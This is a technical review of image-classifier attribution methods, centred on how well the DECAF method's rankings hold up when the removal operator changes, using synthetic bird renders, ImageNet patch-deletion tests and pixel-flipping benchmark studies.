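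| Part | r(t) at five stages | M | E | C | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 0, 0.05, 0.20, 0.35, 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0 | 0 |
| Tail | 0, −0.10, −0.04, 0.20, 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.105 | 0.035 | 0 |
| Eyes | 0, 0.12, 0.08, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.056 |

M ranks the tail first because it has the largest final effect. DECAF ranks the beak first because the beak supports the species from the earliest stages, while the tail initially counts against it. The eyes receive no evidence, even though the model responded to them early on.

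DECAF-3, DECAF-5 and DECAF-9 use three, five and nine stages. The two versions are identical at the start, so r(0) is always zero, and DECAF-3 has only one informative stage besides the endpoint. That halfway stage has twice the endpoint's weight. With finer grids, the endpoint's weight falls from 1/4 to 1/8 and then 1/16, though the stages just before it closely resemble it. If all five parts share one set of intact images, the three DECAF variants need 18, 30 and 54 model runs per bird, while RISE needs 512 in the same comparison.

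Lei You proves that this split into evidence, contradiction and fragility is unique under a few conditions. The three amounts must add up to the size of the response, the gate must send all responses to fragility when the final effect is negligible, and otherwise the sign must decide between evidence and contradiction. These conditions nearly define the method, so the theorem mainly confirms that the method is consistent. The theorem has no bearing on whether E ranks parts better than M does.

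An experiment on simpler rendered scenes gives some reason to think that E reflects what a classifier relies on. Lei You trained networks to recognise an object's shape in scenes where wall colour was correlated with the label at 0.95 or 0.99. At checkpoints during training, Lei You compared accuracy when wall colour predicted the label with accuracy when the relation was reversed. A large gap meant that the network had learned to use wall colour as a shortcut. The gap varied during six of the eight training runs, and in all six it tended to be larger when the evidence for wall colour exceeded the evidence for shape by a wider margin.

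### Scores under the held-out operators

The bird experiment used three standard image classifiers. ResNet-50 and VGG-16 are convolutional networks, which recognize an image by combining small local patterns. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another. For each network, Lei You kept only the images that it classified correctly and that every method in the comparison covered. This left 499 images for ResNet-50, 497 for VGG-16 and 488 for ViT-B/16.

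For each image, Lei You correlated the scores of the five parts with the held-out target. The reported score averages these correlations within each network, then averages the three networks equally. The 95% intervals come from 1,000 bootstrap samples. Each sample redraws the images at random, keeping all results for an image together, and recomputes the scores.

| Method | Agreement with held-out effects | 95% interval |
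|---|---|---|
| DECAF-9 | 0.406 | 0.388 to 0.425 |
| DECAF-5 | 0.403 | 0.385 to 0.422 |
| DECAF-3 | 0.372 | 0.353 to 0.392 |
| Endpoint M | 0.324 | 0.303 to 0.344 |
| RISE, 512 masks | 0.302 | 0.283 to 0.321 |
| KernelSHAP, 512 samples | 0.299 | 0.278 to 0.319 |
| Integrated gradients, 32 steps | 0.271 | 0.251 to 0.290 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.197 | 0.176 to 0.217 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.019 | −0.002 to 0.042 |
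| SmoothGrad | −0.045 | −0.065 to −0.023 |

DECAF-9 beats M by 0.083 (interval 0.067 to 0.099), and DECAF-5 achieves 96% of that gain. The gain is about the same as correcting one swap between neighbours in an otherwise perfect ranking for five out of six birds. The improvement is real on these images, but all the methods still get much of the order wrong.

The comparison with M is also the fairest one in the table, because M and DECAF both use the same pairs of images, which show where the parts are and how the model reacts when one of them changes. Integrated gradients, RISE and DeepLIFT don't use these pairs, so their lower scores could reflect the missing information as much as any weakness in how they explain the model. KernelSHAP scores highest when the target is its own deletion game, but slightly below M here.

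### The same rankings under native removal

Lei You also compared M and DECAF with the native target. There, M beats every version of DECAF on all three networks.

| Network | M, native | M, held-out | DECAF-9, native | DECAF-9, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.757 | 0.388 | 0.616 | 0.451 |
| VGG-16 | 1.000 | 0.306 | 0.901 | 0.293 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.983 | 0.277 | 0.850 | 0.475 |
| Average | 0.913 | 0.324 | 0.789 | 0.406 |

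M's high native score is expected, because M is the absolute value of the effects in the target and differs from them only where a removal raises the model's score.

In the results published by Hesse and colleagues, converted from their 0-to-1 scale, integrated gradients has a native correlation of 0.18 on ResNet-50, 0.34 on VGG-16 and 0.30 on ViT-B/16. The average is 0.27, the same as its held-out score in Lei You's table. M's lead over integrated gradients therefore shrinks from 0.64 under the native operator to 0.05 under the held-out ones. The two papers may have run integrated gradients with different settings, so the exact match is partly luck. Still, integrated gradients never removes a part, so changing the removal rule was unlikely to lower its score much.

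RISE is harder to compare because the native run used 6,000 masks and the held-out run only 512. Its correlation averages 0.38 in the native run and 0.30 in the held-out run, but using fewer masks makes the scores noisier, which alone could lower the correlation. The native run came within 0.005 of the published score on all three networks, which shows that the implementation is sound.

The VGG-16 row also shows how well the operators agree with each other, which the preprint does not address directly. On that network, M reproduces the native ranking to three decimal places. If both runs used the same network, M's held-out score of 0.306 is therefore also the agreement between native removal and the held-out operators. An attribution could describe native removal perfectly and still score no more than about 0.31 in the held-out test.

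The same reasoning gives a range for ViT-B/16. Replacing M with the true native effects can change the average held-out score by at most √(2(1 − 0.983)), or 0.18, so the agreement between the native and held-out operators is between 0.09 and 0.46. DECAF-9 scored 0.475, so it predicted the held-out effects slightly better than a perfect account of native removal could have.

These calculations assume that both runs used the same networks. The native run used the trained networks that Hesse and colleagues released, but the description of the held-out run omits this detail. The image counts suggest that the networks were the same. Correct answers on 499, 497 and 488 of the 500 test images give accuracies of 99.8%, 99.4% and 97.6%, which round to the 100%, 99% and 98% that Hesse and colleagues report. This match is not proof, because two well-trained copies of one architecture can have similar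 accuracy.

M's drop alone is not a reason to distrust M. The classifiers were trained on images of birds with parts cleanly removed, but not on images with a smeared wing or scenery pasted over one eye, so the held-out target is more likely to include responses to unfamiliar images.

### One network accounts for most of the gain

The gain averages 0.083 but varies widely by network. The best of the three DECAF versions on each network beats M by 0.197 on ViT-B/16 and 0.064 on ResNet-50, but trails it by 0.008 on VGG-16. The transformer, ViT-B/16, contributes about four-fifths of the average. On the two convolutional networks, DECAF-9 leads M by only 0.025 on average.

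The bootstrap intervals redraw images but keep the three networks fixed, so they do not cover variation between networks. They show that the result would probably hold for images of new birds with the same networks. For a new architecture, the evidence is DECAF-9's differences on the three networks, which are 0.063, −0.013 and 0.198. A standard interval for their average runs from about −0.18 to 0.35. That calculation is crude with so few networks, but it shows that the experiment cannot establish a gain for image classifiers in general. Lei You likewise describes the pattern as empirical, not as a law about architectures.

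Scores also change when the same architecture is retrained. Hesse and colleagues trained each network twice and compared the native scores of two gradient-based methods across the runs. The largest change was 0.031 on their scale, or about 0.06 in correlation. Two methods' scores may well change together when a network is retrained, so the difference between them could vary less than this. But the ResNet-50 gain is about as large as this variation between runs, and the transformer's gain is roughly three times as large.

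In the original benchmark, Hesse and colleagues also found that the ranking of methods such as RISE and Input×Gradient changed across the three architectures, and they recommended testing new methods on several of them. DECAF's results support this recommendation, because testing only VGG-16 would have suggested that the intermediate stages were useless, and testing only ViT-B/16 would have given more than twice the average gain.

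### Why partly revealed birds might carry over

Nobody has yet shown why the intermediate stages help, so the explanations below are conjectures.

One possible explanation is simple averaging. Each stage measures the effect of the same part under somewhat different conditions, so averaging over stages may cancel some of their quirks, just as averaging over operators does in the earlier model of shared and operator-specific effects. That model also predicts that the average will do worse than M when the target is M's own operator, which happened on all three networks. But this explanation requires the quirks of different stages to be fairly independent, and it doesn't explain why VGG-16 gained nothing.

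Redundancy is another possible explanation. The endpoint effect can be small even for a part the model relies on, because other parts of the bird can compensate for its absence. They can't do so as easily while the rest of the bird is still blurred, so the missing part's effect may show more clearly. KernelSHAP's result counts against at least the simplest form of this explanation, since KernelSHAP also measures parts of the image while others are absent, yet it scored slightly below M.

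DECAF could also transfer well because it shares a flaw with the held-out operators. If the reveal for the bird images starts from a blur, as it does in the natural-image experiments, the model receives degraded images in the early stages. Telea's algorithm also leaves a blur when it fills a large part. If the network reacts strongly to blurred wings, they would get a high evidence score and a large inpainting effect even if the network relies on them less in clean images. Good transfer between two kinds of image damage would then not make the ranking a better account of how the network recognises ordinary birds.

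Experiments could tell these explanations apart. If shared blur is the cause, the gain should shrink when the reveal starts from noise or a flat colour, and it should be larger for inpainting than for texture replacement. If averaging is the cause, the starting image should matter less, and a plain average of several removal operators should do about as well as DECAF.

### What the combined score leaves open

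Lei You reports one score per method for both held-out operators together, so the results can't show whether the gain appeared under inpainting, texture replacement or both. The two could easily behave differently, and each may give reasonable effects for some parts and misleading ones for others. Inpainting the eyes would spread the head's colour over them, which is close to native removal, while texture replacement would put a patch of scenery in the middle of the face. A tail stands mostly against the background, so a patch of scenery is the more natural fill there.

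Texture replacement does have the advantage on this dataset that the pasted texture should carry little information about the species, since Hesse and colleagues found that removing a background object almost never lowered the correct species' logit by 5% or more on any of the three networks. The texture's edges and its position on the bird may still affect the model.

The combined score also depends on whether the evaluator averages before or after correlating. An evaluator can correlate the attribution with each operator's effects and average the two correlations, or average the effects first and correlate once. In the earlier model with equal variances, an attribution that captured only the shared content would score 0.71 by the first procedure and 0.82 by the second, because averaging the effects reduces the variation specific to each operator. An operator with much larger effects than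 the other would also dominate the averaged effects.

The correlation r between inpainting and texture replacement is also missing. It would show how high a single ranking could score, because one ranking's average correlation with the two can be at most √((1 + r)/2). That limit is 0.81 if r = 0.3 and 0.71 if r = 0. DECAF's 0.406 is far below both, so disagreement between the held-out operators can't account for most of the remaining error unless they order the parts in nearly opposite ways.

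The bird experiment also doesn't show which step of DECAF produces the gain, because it compares the full method with M but not with a plain average of the differences along the trajectory. That average would use the same intermediate images without a gate or a split into evidence and contradiction.

One of Lei You's experiments on tabular data suggests that the omission matters. It used 90 models trained on forest-cover records with two added features, one of which sometimes changed how the other affected the prediction. The experiment measured how often a feature's effect kept its direction when the context changed. Across the models, this rate had a rank correlation of 0.864 with DECAF's evidence, 0.878 with the plain signed average of the trajectory, and 0.657 with M. Most of the improvement over M came from using the trajectory at all. If the same is true of the birds, the result supports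 measuring partial reveals but offers little support for how DECAF divides them.

### Repeating the experiment

The held-out bird scores come from a single-author preprint, and its author also designed the method that ranked first. Some details suggest careful work, including the RISE check and the report that VGG-16 gained nothing. But the author chose the operators, the metric and the settings of the rival methods, and different choices might have reduced the method's lead over them. One obvious addition would be to include RISE with 6,000 masks in the held-out test.

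Both held-out operators are also simple. A generative inpainter trained on the birds would leave fewer seams and blurs, but it might paint the missing part back in. Since the species are random combinations of parts, the rest of a bird gives little information about a missing beak beyond what the species implies. But an inpainter that had learned the 50 species could often infer the right beak from the other four parts.

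Other researchers have much of what they need to run such tests. Hesse and colleagues provide the dataset (about 1.6 GB) and a framework for evaluating new methods. In October 2023 they released the code that renders the birds, so researchers can create new operators by changing the 3D scene instead of editing finished images.

A particularly useful operator would give a bird another species' beak, tail or wings. Most of the combinations would be new to the classifier, but every part would be familiar, and the image would have no blur, seam or misplaced scenery. The swap would remove the original part's information but add evidence for other species, so its effects would measure something slightly different from those of native removal. If DECAF still beat M on such birds, its advantage could not come from a shared sensitivity to damaged images.

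## Natural-image tests with the same and with different interventions

Nobody can re-render a photograph of a bird without its beak, so tests on natural images have to delete something from the finished picture. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2024) makes such tests fairer by first training the network on images with deletions. Lei You used the paper's test, the in-domain single-deletion score (IDSDS), alongside the held-out bird test, so matched and held-out scores can be compared.

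### Making deletion familiar to the network

IDSDS divides a photograph into a 4 × 4 grid. It greys out one of the 16 patches at a time and records how far the logit of the correct class falls. The score is the average Spearman correlation between these 16 drops and the attributions summed within each patch.

Before the test, Hesse and colleagues fine-tune the network for 30 epochs, deleting one of 16 patches at random from half of the training images. Fine-tuning therefore uses 16 intact images for every image missing any particular patch. The test has the same proportions because it compares the intact image with each of its 16 altered versions.

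After fine-tuning, deleting a patch still lowered accuracy, but by less. With the most damaging patch deleted from each photograph, ResNet-50's accuracy was 41.9% before fine-tuning and 54.0% afterwards. Its accuracy on intact photographs barely changed (76.1% before and 76.9% after). Part of the original drop therefore probably came from the unfamiliar grey square rather than from the loss of what it covered.

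The grid is deliberately independent of the picture's content, so that a randomly chosen square gives no clue to the class. If a hole were cut along the outline of a bird instead, the network could identify the class from the shape of the hole.

Fine-tuning also changed which methods did best. On the original ResNet-50, Grad-CAM scored highest, at 0.342. It builds a coarse heat map from the network's last convolutional layer. Integrated gradients with a baseline of random pixel values scored 0.261. On the fine-tuned network, Grad-CAM fell to 0.236, while integrated gradients stayed almost the same at 0.255. Both networks were tested with grey fill, so some of Grad-CAM's earlier lead may have come from the original network's reaction to unfamiliar images. The two networks' rankings of all the methods still correlated at 0.89.

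The best score, 0.797, came from the built-in explanations of BagNet-33, a network that averages evidence from small, separately processed image regions. No method exceeded 0.255 on the fine-tuned ResNet-50. These results fit the theory of additive models.

IDSDS solves the out-of-distribution problem for only one operator. A network trained on images with grey squares may still behave abnormally when the squares are blurred or inpainted instead. However, Hesse and colleagues repeated the procedure with random noise and with blur as the fill, and the ranking of methods hardly changed. The correlation with the zero-fill ranking was 0.99 for noise and 0.96 for blur.

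But they fine-tuned a new network for each fill and compared the average scores of methods rather than the effects of patches, so this did not test transfer. The same methods could score best with two fills even if the patches of every photograph ranked quite differently by effect. To test transfer, researchers could fine-tune one network on several fills together, then measure how well the patch effects agree between fills.

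IDSDS also deletes only one patch at a time, so it can miss redundant content. The amount of content removed can matter even when the fill stays the same. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026) altered the ventricle in heart ultrasound videos, either in two frames or throughout the clip, and the two versions led to opposite conclusions about whether the model used the ventricle.

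### Matched scores and held-out scores

Lei You ran IDSDS on the same three architectures as the bird test. Removing misclassified images from a sample of 10,000 photographs left between 7,189 and 8,285 per network. The table compares the results with the held-out bird scores.

| Method | IDSDS | Birds, held-out operators |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.447 | 0.299 |
| DECAF-9 | 0.379 | 0.406 |
| Endpoint M | 0.371 | 0.324 |
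| DeepLIFT | 0.341 | 0.197 |
| Integrated gradients, random baseline (IG-U) | 0.295 | 0.200 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.242 | 0.271 |
| RISE | 0.179 | 0.302 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.098 | 0.019 |
| SmoothGrad | −0.015 | −0.045 |

A check on all 50,000 validation images gave almost the same scores as the smaller sample for the four methods tested. M scored 0.371, DECAF-5 scored 0.363, and integrated gradients scored 0.294 with the random baseline and 0.240 with the zero baseline. The check did not include KernelSHAP or DECAF-9, so KernelSHAP's first place and DECAF-9's lead of 0.007 over M come only from the smaller sample.

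The order of methods differs considerably between the two tests. The rank correlation between the columns is 0.32 across the first seven rows. It rises to 0.68 with the last two rows, Input×Gradient and SmoothGrad, included, because these methods do badly in both tests.

KernelSHAP ranks first on ImageNet when the test uses the same patch deletions it uses to compute its scores, but falls to fourth, practically level with RISE, under inpainting and texture replacement. Its scores can capture the network's reaction to grey squares as well as to the loss of content. Both help predict the effect of patch deletion, but the reaction to grey squares is less useful for predicting the effect of a different fill.

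Sampling error is an unlikely cause of the fall. Five bird parts have only 32 possible subsets, so 512 samples were ample if KernelSHAP treated the parts as its features. The photographs, the trained networks and the number of features also differ between the two tests, so the table can't show how much of the fall the operator caused. KernelSHAP's score on native bird-part removal would help to separate these causes, but Lei You's native comparison doesn't include it.

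Lei You ran RISE with two fills on both datasets, which allows a more direct comparison. On ImageNet, where the target uses zero fill, RISE scored 0.179 with zeros and 0.111 with random values. On the bird dataset, where neither fill matches the target, it scored 0.302 with zeros and 0.294 with random values. Zero fill gave a clear advantage only when the target also used it, which is consistent with RISE benefiting from being tested with the same operator it uses.

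Integrated gradients showed no benefit from sharing a reference value with the target. On ImageNet, its random baseline did better than its zero baseline, even though the target uses zeros. Sharing the value may matter less for this method because it never removes single patches.

A map made without using the network would also be a useful baseline. A blob in the middle of the image might score reasonably well, because ImageNet objects tend to be near the centre, but neither paper lists one among its methods. Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) show how useful such controls are in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*. They tested heat maps for a detector of AI-generated photographs by deleting the highlighted regions and measuring the change in the detector's score.

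On an early version of the detector, none of the maps Kuturin and colleagues tested had a measurable advantage over a random map. On the final version, 12 of 17 maps beat the random map on edited photographs and 8 beat it on fully generated ones. No variant of Grad-CAM showed an advantage on either set, although Grad-CAM is among the better methods on IDSDS. The researchers used only one replacement strategy, and they warn that passing their test doesn't establish that a map is faithful.

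### The lost sign

M's score of 0.371 on IDSDS is surprisingly low. Lei You compared the stored endpoint effects with the target effects and found that they were identical, so their correlation should be 1.

M scores below 1 because it discards the sign, while Hesse and colleagues define the target as the signed drop in the logit. Lei You's figures confirm that the target is signed, because M would have scored about 1 against absolute effects.

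The cost of losing the sign has an exact formula. Rank the n patches of one photograph by absolute effect, from R = 1 for the smallest to R = n for the largest. If there are no ties, M's correlation with the signed effects is

1 − 6 Σ R(R − 1) / (n³ − n),

where the sum covers only the patches with negative effects. With 16 patches, the denominator is 4,080. A single negative effect costs nothing if it is the smallest of the 16, but 0.35 if it is the largest.

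If a fraction p of the effects are negative, and negative effects are equally common at every effect size, the average correlation is 1 − 2p. Under that assumption, M's scores give a rough estimate of how often deleting a patch raised the logit of the correct class.

| Network | M on IDSDS | Estimated share of negative effects |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.671 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.384 | 31% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.058 | 47% |

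The true shares are higher if the largest effects are mostly positive, which seems likely. Although M contains the exact size of every effect, it does worse on the transformer than integrated gradients with a zero baseline (0.062 against 0.125 on the full validation set).

Hesse and colleagues found other evidence that an attribution's sign matters. On ResNet-50, taking absolute values lowered the score of integrated gradients from 0.255 to 0.125 with the random baseline, and from 0.196 to 0.111 with the zero baseline. But absolute values raised the random-baseline score from 0.198 to 0.273 in a test that deleted patches cumulatively, using attributions computed once on the intact image. They suggest that the sign matters more when little of the image is missing, and the size matters more when much of it is.

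Lei You's comparison is therefore missing a baseline, the signed endpoint effect, which needs no additional model runs and would score exactly 1 on IDSDS. Lei You writes that the endpoint carries "most of the attribution signal" when the evaluation repeats the same intervention, but on this target it carries all of the signal. DECAF-9's lead of 0.007 over M is thus not evidence that the intermediate stages help in a matched test. DECAF's evidence score also drops the sign, so giving it the sign of the endpoint effect would probably raise its IDSDS score considerably.

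The sign may also explain part of KernelSHAP's fall relative to M. KernelSHAP keeps the sign, which is a large advantage on ImageNet, where many patches have negative effects. Keeping the sign helps less on the bird images because removing a bird part rarely raises the score.

A signed endpoint would probably change the bird results less. On VGG-16 and the transformer, M already ranked the parts almost exactly as native removal did, so restoring the sign would hardly alter its ranking. The transformer contributed most of DECAF's average gain. If both runs used the same networks, DECAF-9 scored higher there than a perfect account of native removal could have, so the lost sign can't explain the transformer gain.

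The result for ResNet-50 is less certain. M's native score of 0.757 suggests that about one in eight removals raised the correct species' logit, and DECAF-9 beat M by only 0.063 in the held-out test. If the held-out target is also signed, using the signed endpoint could close that gap.

### Removing object parts from photographs

The PartImageNet dataset outlines object parts in real photographs, which allows a test closer to the bird experiment. Lei You measured the effect of removing each part and compared it with several attributions. Removing each part in turn scored 0.477, and Part-LIME, a version of LIME that works on whole parts, scored 0.478. DECAF-9 scored lower, at 0.363, about the same as M (0.364) but better than RISE (0.299) and integrated gradients (0.289).

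Lei You treats this dataset as a boundary case because methods that remove parts are unusually close to the target. That is fair, but M also measures the effect of altering each part and still trails direct removal by 0.113. If both use the same fill, M is the absolute value of the direct-removal score, and losing the sign explains the whole gap.

Direct removal would have scored 1 if it had repeated the target's intervention exactly. It scored 0.477, so the two measurements must differ in some way, perhaps in the fill. If the fill is the difference, the score measures how well two ways of removing the same parts from real photographs agree. Changing the fill alone would then reduce an attribution's agreement by about half, even if it had perfect outlines and the right parts.

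Exact Shapley values scored 0.433 on the same parts, lower than direct removal, as the theory predicts when the target removes one part at a time. KernelSHAP, which estimates those values by sampling, scored 0.426, so sampling lowered the score only slightly.

DECAF's lead over integrated gradients also depends on the network. Lei You repeated the comparison on 238 PartImageNet photographs with DINOv2, a vision model with about a billion parameters. DECAF-9 scored 0.220, while integrated gradients scored 0.222 with 16 steps and 0.213 with 32.

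### Changing the reveal path and adding corruptions

Lei You's remaining tests on photographs rank whole models or pairs of images, so they provide no direct evidence about feature rankings. They use ImageNet-9, which sorts photographs into nine broad classes and supplies versions of each object on different backgrounds. Each pair shows the same object on a background from its own class and on one from another class, so only the background differs and there are no parts to rank.

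The first test used two paths from the shared blur to the same two final images to check whether the path affects how models compare. One path sharpened the whole image gradually, and the other revealed it square by square on an 8 × 8 grid. Revealing squares increased the total response (the sum of evidence, contradiction and fragility) by almost 80%. Evidence barely changed, while fragility more than quadrupled.

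Lei You then ranked 72 classifiers by their average response under each path. When the new background came from a random class, the two paths' rankings correlated at 0.17 for total response and 0.86 for evidence. When it came from the next class in a fixed order, the correlations were 0.26 and 0.77.

Total response depends heavily on the path, so it is a poor basis for comparing models. But M would have scored exactly 1 in this test because it uses only the final images. Evidence is stable partly for the same reason, since the final difference determines which intermediate responses count as evidence. This experiment kept the final altered image fixed, whereas a held-out operator would change it.

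The second test introduced new alterations. It began with pairs whose endpoint effect was below 0.02, meaning that changing the background made almost no difference. Lei You then applied blur, noise, pixelation, colour shifts and shuffled patches to the background, each at two strengths. A pair counted as sensitive if any of these changed the predicted class or moved the probability of the correct class by at least 0.20.

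Fragility predicted which pairs were sensitive with an AUROC of 0.878. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen sensitive pair scores higher than a randomly chosen insensitive one, so 0.5 is chance. The AUROC was 0.433 for total response and 0.316 for M.

These figures don't fit the description of the test. When the endpoint effect is negligible, DECAF counts the entire response as fragility, so fragility and total response are equal for every such pair and must have the same AUROC.

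The calculation may also have included pairs with larger endpoint effects and counted them all as insensitive, which could explain fragility's high score. DECAF defines fragility as zero for those pairs, so much of the score would follow from that definition. A simpler predictor that ranks the smallest endpoint effects first would score 1 − 0.316 = 0.684 without using any intermediate images.

One of the five corruptions, blur, is also not entirely new to DECAF, because the reveal path starts from a blurred image. A cleaner test would exclude the blur corruption, keep only pairs with negligible endpoint effects, and check whether larger intermediate responses still predict sensitivity to the other four corruptions.

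## Benchmark studies that vary the removal operator

The tests so far altered one part of an image at a time. Most published comparisons of attribution methods instead remove parts cumulatively, in a procedure called pixel flipping, and usually use a single fill. Researchers who repeated the procedure with several fills found that the choice of fill can change which method ranks first.

### Pixel flipping and the two removal orders

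Pixel flipping removes the parts of an image one after another, in order of their attribution scores, and runs the model after each step. It then plots class probability against the share of the image removed and grades the attribution by the curve's average height. A low average is better when the most influential parts are removed first, because a good attribution makes the curve fall steeply, while a high average is better in the reverse order, because the curve should stay high for as long as possible.

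In *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024) point out that removing the highest-ranked pixels first tests the top of an attribution's ranking, while removing the lowest-ranked first tests the bottom. They remove at most 15% of the pixels because each step moves the image further from the training data.

Papers often report "deletion" and "insertion" curves. Deletion usually removes the most influential parts of an image first, while insertion starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the most influential parts first. With the same fill, insertion produces the same images as removing the least influential parts first, but in reverse order, so those two curves have the same average. But many evaluators delete to black or grey and insert from a blur, so their deletion and insertion curves differ in the removal operator as well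 as the order.

### Forty versions of one benchmark

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, ran 40 versions of pixel flipping on 100 ImageNet photographs. They combined five ways of filling in the removed pixels, four ways of dividing the image (into 25, 100, 500 or 5,000 groups of neighbouring pixels), and two ResNet-50 networks that differ only in their training. The fills were the dataset's mean colour, pixels from a random training image, a single colour drawn from the photograph, Telea's inpainting algorithm, and a diffusion model that generates realistic content for the removed region.

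In each version, they ranked several gradient-based methods, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and a random baseline. LRP passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the inputs at each layer. The 40 versions produced 17 different rankings when they removed the most influential parts first, and 23 when they removed the least influential parts first.

One of their examples compares integrated gradients, LRP and saliency, which scores a pixel by the size of its gradient. When the most influential parts were removed first, training-image fill ranked integrated gradients first, LRP second and saliency third, while diffusion fill ranked LRP first, saliency second and integrated gradients third. Removing the least influential parts first swapped the two rankings, so integrated gradients came last with training-image fill and first with diffusion fill. A researcher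 who wanted to promote integrated gradients could therefore get a favourable result with either fill by choosing the removal order.

The counts of 17 and 23 overstate the effect of the fill, because the versions also differ in the network and the size of the parts. Two networks can rely on different pixels, and a method may explain one better than the other. With only 100 photographs, methods with nearly equal scores could also swap ranks by chance.

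### What the out-of-model-scope score measures

Blücher and colleagues introduced the reference-out-of-model-scope score (R-OMS) to find out which versions to trust. They remove parts of the photograph in random order and record the probability the network still gives its original class. The average of this probability over the whole removal equals the pixel-flipping score of a random attribution. They interpret a high R-OMS as a sign that the operator is reliable, because the network can still use the part of the photograph that remains.

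The score needs to refer to the original class because the network's highest probability for any class can rise again late in the removal. Pixels from another photograph may show a different object, and a grid of filled squares may look like a checkerboard, so the network can assign a high probability to a class that matches the fill.

Diffusion fill had the highest R-OMS on both networks. Pixels from training images scored low even though they were real, because they did not match the rest of the picture. Grey patches badly affected one ResNet-50 but had little effect on the other, whose training had included heavy image alterations. An operator's reliability therefore depends on the network, and people cannot judge it by looking at the altered image. The fill affected R-OMS more than the network or the number or shape of the parts did.

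However, R-OMS has a weakness as a measure of quality, because a high score can mean that the operator does little damage or that it removes little information. An operator that changed nothing would get the highest possible score, and so would an inpainter that restored every missing part perfectly.

Blücher and colleagues found some independent evidence for diffusion fill. With a vision transformer, an evaluator can drop input patches without replacing them. Diffusion fill gave nearly the same R-OMS as dropping patches, and the network's internal activations for the remaining patches were also similar. If the diffusion model had mostly restored the missing evidence, the results of the two methods should have differed more.

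### How the symmetric score is computed

R-OMS also limits what each removal order can detect. If random removal gives an average probability of 0.2, removing the most influential parts first can lower it by at most 0.2, while removing the least influential first can raise it by up to 0.8. With a gentle fill and a random average of 0.8, these limits are reversed. The measured gaps between methods followed this pattern. Across the 40 versions, the size of the gaps had a Pearson correlation with R-OMS of 0.88 when the most influential parts were removed first and −0.92 when the least influential were removed first.

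The symmetric relevance gain (SRG) adds the improvements over random removal in both orders. Write MIF and LIF for the average probabilities with the most and the least influential parts removed first. Then

SRG = (R-OMS − MIF) + (LIF − R-OMS) = LIF − MIF.

The random baseline cancels, so the SRG is the difference between the average probabilities for the two removal orders. In an invented example with three parts, removing them in one order takes the probability from 0.9 to 0.3, 0.1 and then 0, while the other order takes it from 0.9 to 0.8, 0.6 and then 0. The averages are 0.325 and 0.575, so the SRG is 0.25. A harsher fill that lowered both averages by 0.1 would leave the SRG unchanged.

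With SRG, the 40 versions gave only 7 rankings, and the remaining disagreements were between neighbouring, low-ranked methods. LRP's scores also became much steadier, with a variance across versions of 0.0005 for the sum of the two gains, compared with 0.0110 and 0.0128 for the separate gains. This implies that the two gains had a correlation of about −0.98, so when a change in set-up lowered LRP's gain in one order, it almost always raised the gain in the other by a similar amount.

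SRG therefore removes a fill's general effect on the network's confidence, but not the network's reactions to particular filled parts. If grey patches distort the measured importance of wings more than that of beaks, both curves still contain that distortion.

### Maps built with one fill and scored with another

Two older studies used generative fills within the explanation method and also tested the resulting maps with other operators. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) introduced FIDO in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*. FIDO searches for a small set of pixels that keeps the class score high when a fill replaces all the others. They built maps with six fills: the mean colour, blur, noise, the average of nearby visible pixels, and two generative models. The stronger generative model was an inpainter called CA-GAN.

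Chang and colleagues scored all the maps with CA-GAN, replacing pixels in order of importance on 1,533 photographs and counting how many it took to lower the class score by a given percentage. The CA-GAN maps did best, though Chang and colleagues acknowledge that these maps may have had an advantage because they were built and scored with the same operator. They point out that maps built with the other generative model and with the local average also beat those built with mean colour, blur or noise. CA-GAN was a held-out operator for all of these. But the other generative model and the local average also fill a hole from its surroundings, as CA-GAN does, so the held-out operator was similar to the ones used to build those maps.

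Their cropping test changes the intervention more. It cuts out the smallest box that contains the important pixels, enlarges it to full size, and compares the logarithm of the box's area with the logarithm of the class probability. Lower scores are better. CA-GAN maps scored −0.021, the other generative model 0.433, the local average 0.543, noise 0.728, blur 0.766 and mean colour 0.836. Fills based on the surroundings again did better. However, a box placed in the centre of the image without using the network scored 0.414, so only the CA-GAN maps beat it.

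Agarwal and Nguyen later ran the opposite kind of test. They built maps by greying out, blurring or inpainting image regions, then scored all of the maps by setting pixels to zero, most important first. Lower scores are better. Zero means grey here, so the grey sliding-square and LIME maps were scored with the same fill used to build them, while the inpainted maps were scored with a held-out one. The third method, MP2, blurs a growing region until the class probability reaches chance.

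| Method and its usual fill | ImageNet, usual fill | ImageNet, inpainted | Places365, usual fill | Places365, inpainted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding square, grey | 0.200 | 0.177 | 0.256 | 0.194 |
| LIME, grey | 0.136 | 0.117 | 0.192 | 0.158 |
| MP2, blur | 0.153 | 0.131 | 0.198 | 0.187 |
| Random map | 0.208 | – | 0.215 | – |

The inpainted maps did best in every comparison, even when the grey maps used the same fill as the test. On Places365, a scene dataset, the grey sliding square did worse than a random map.

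Agarwal and Nguyen also evaluated Chang and colleagues' CA-GAN maps. With zero fill, these maps scored 0.164 on ImageNet, and an older blur-based method scored 0.165. The CA-GAN maps had beaten that method under CA-GAN scoring, but their lead almost disappeared under zero fill, although the two papers used different images and settings.

### Does an explainer do best on its own operator?

Blücher and colleagues tested this by computing Shapley values on 25 image parts with four different fills, then scoring each set of values by pixel flipping with all four fills. The table gives the difference in SRG from the Shapley values computed with the benchmark's own fill.

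| Fill in the Shapley values | Scored with mean colour | Scored with training images | Scored with one image colour | Scored with Telea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 0 | −0.065 | −0.007 | −0.070 |
| Training images | −0.001 | 0 | +0.002 | −0.048 |
| One image colour | −0.011 | −0.061 | 0 | −0.062 |
| Telea | −0.044 | −0.072 | −0.036 | 0 |

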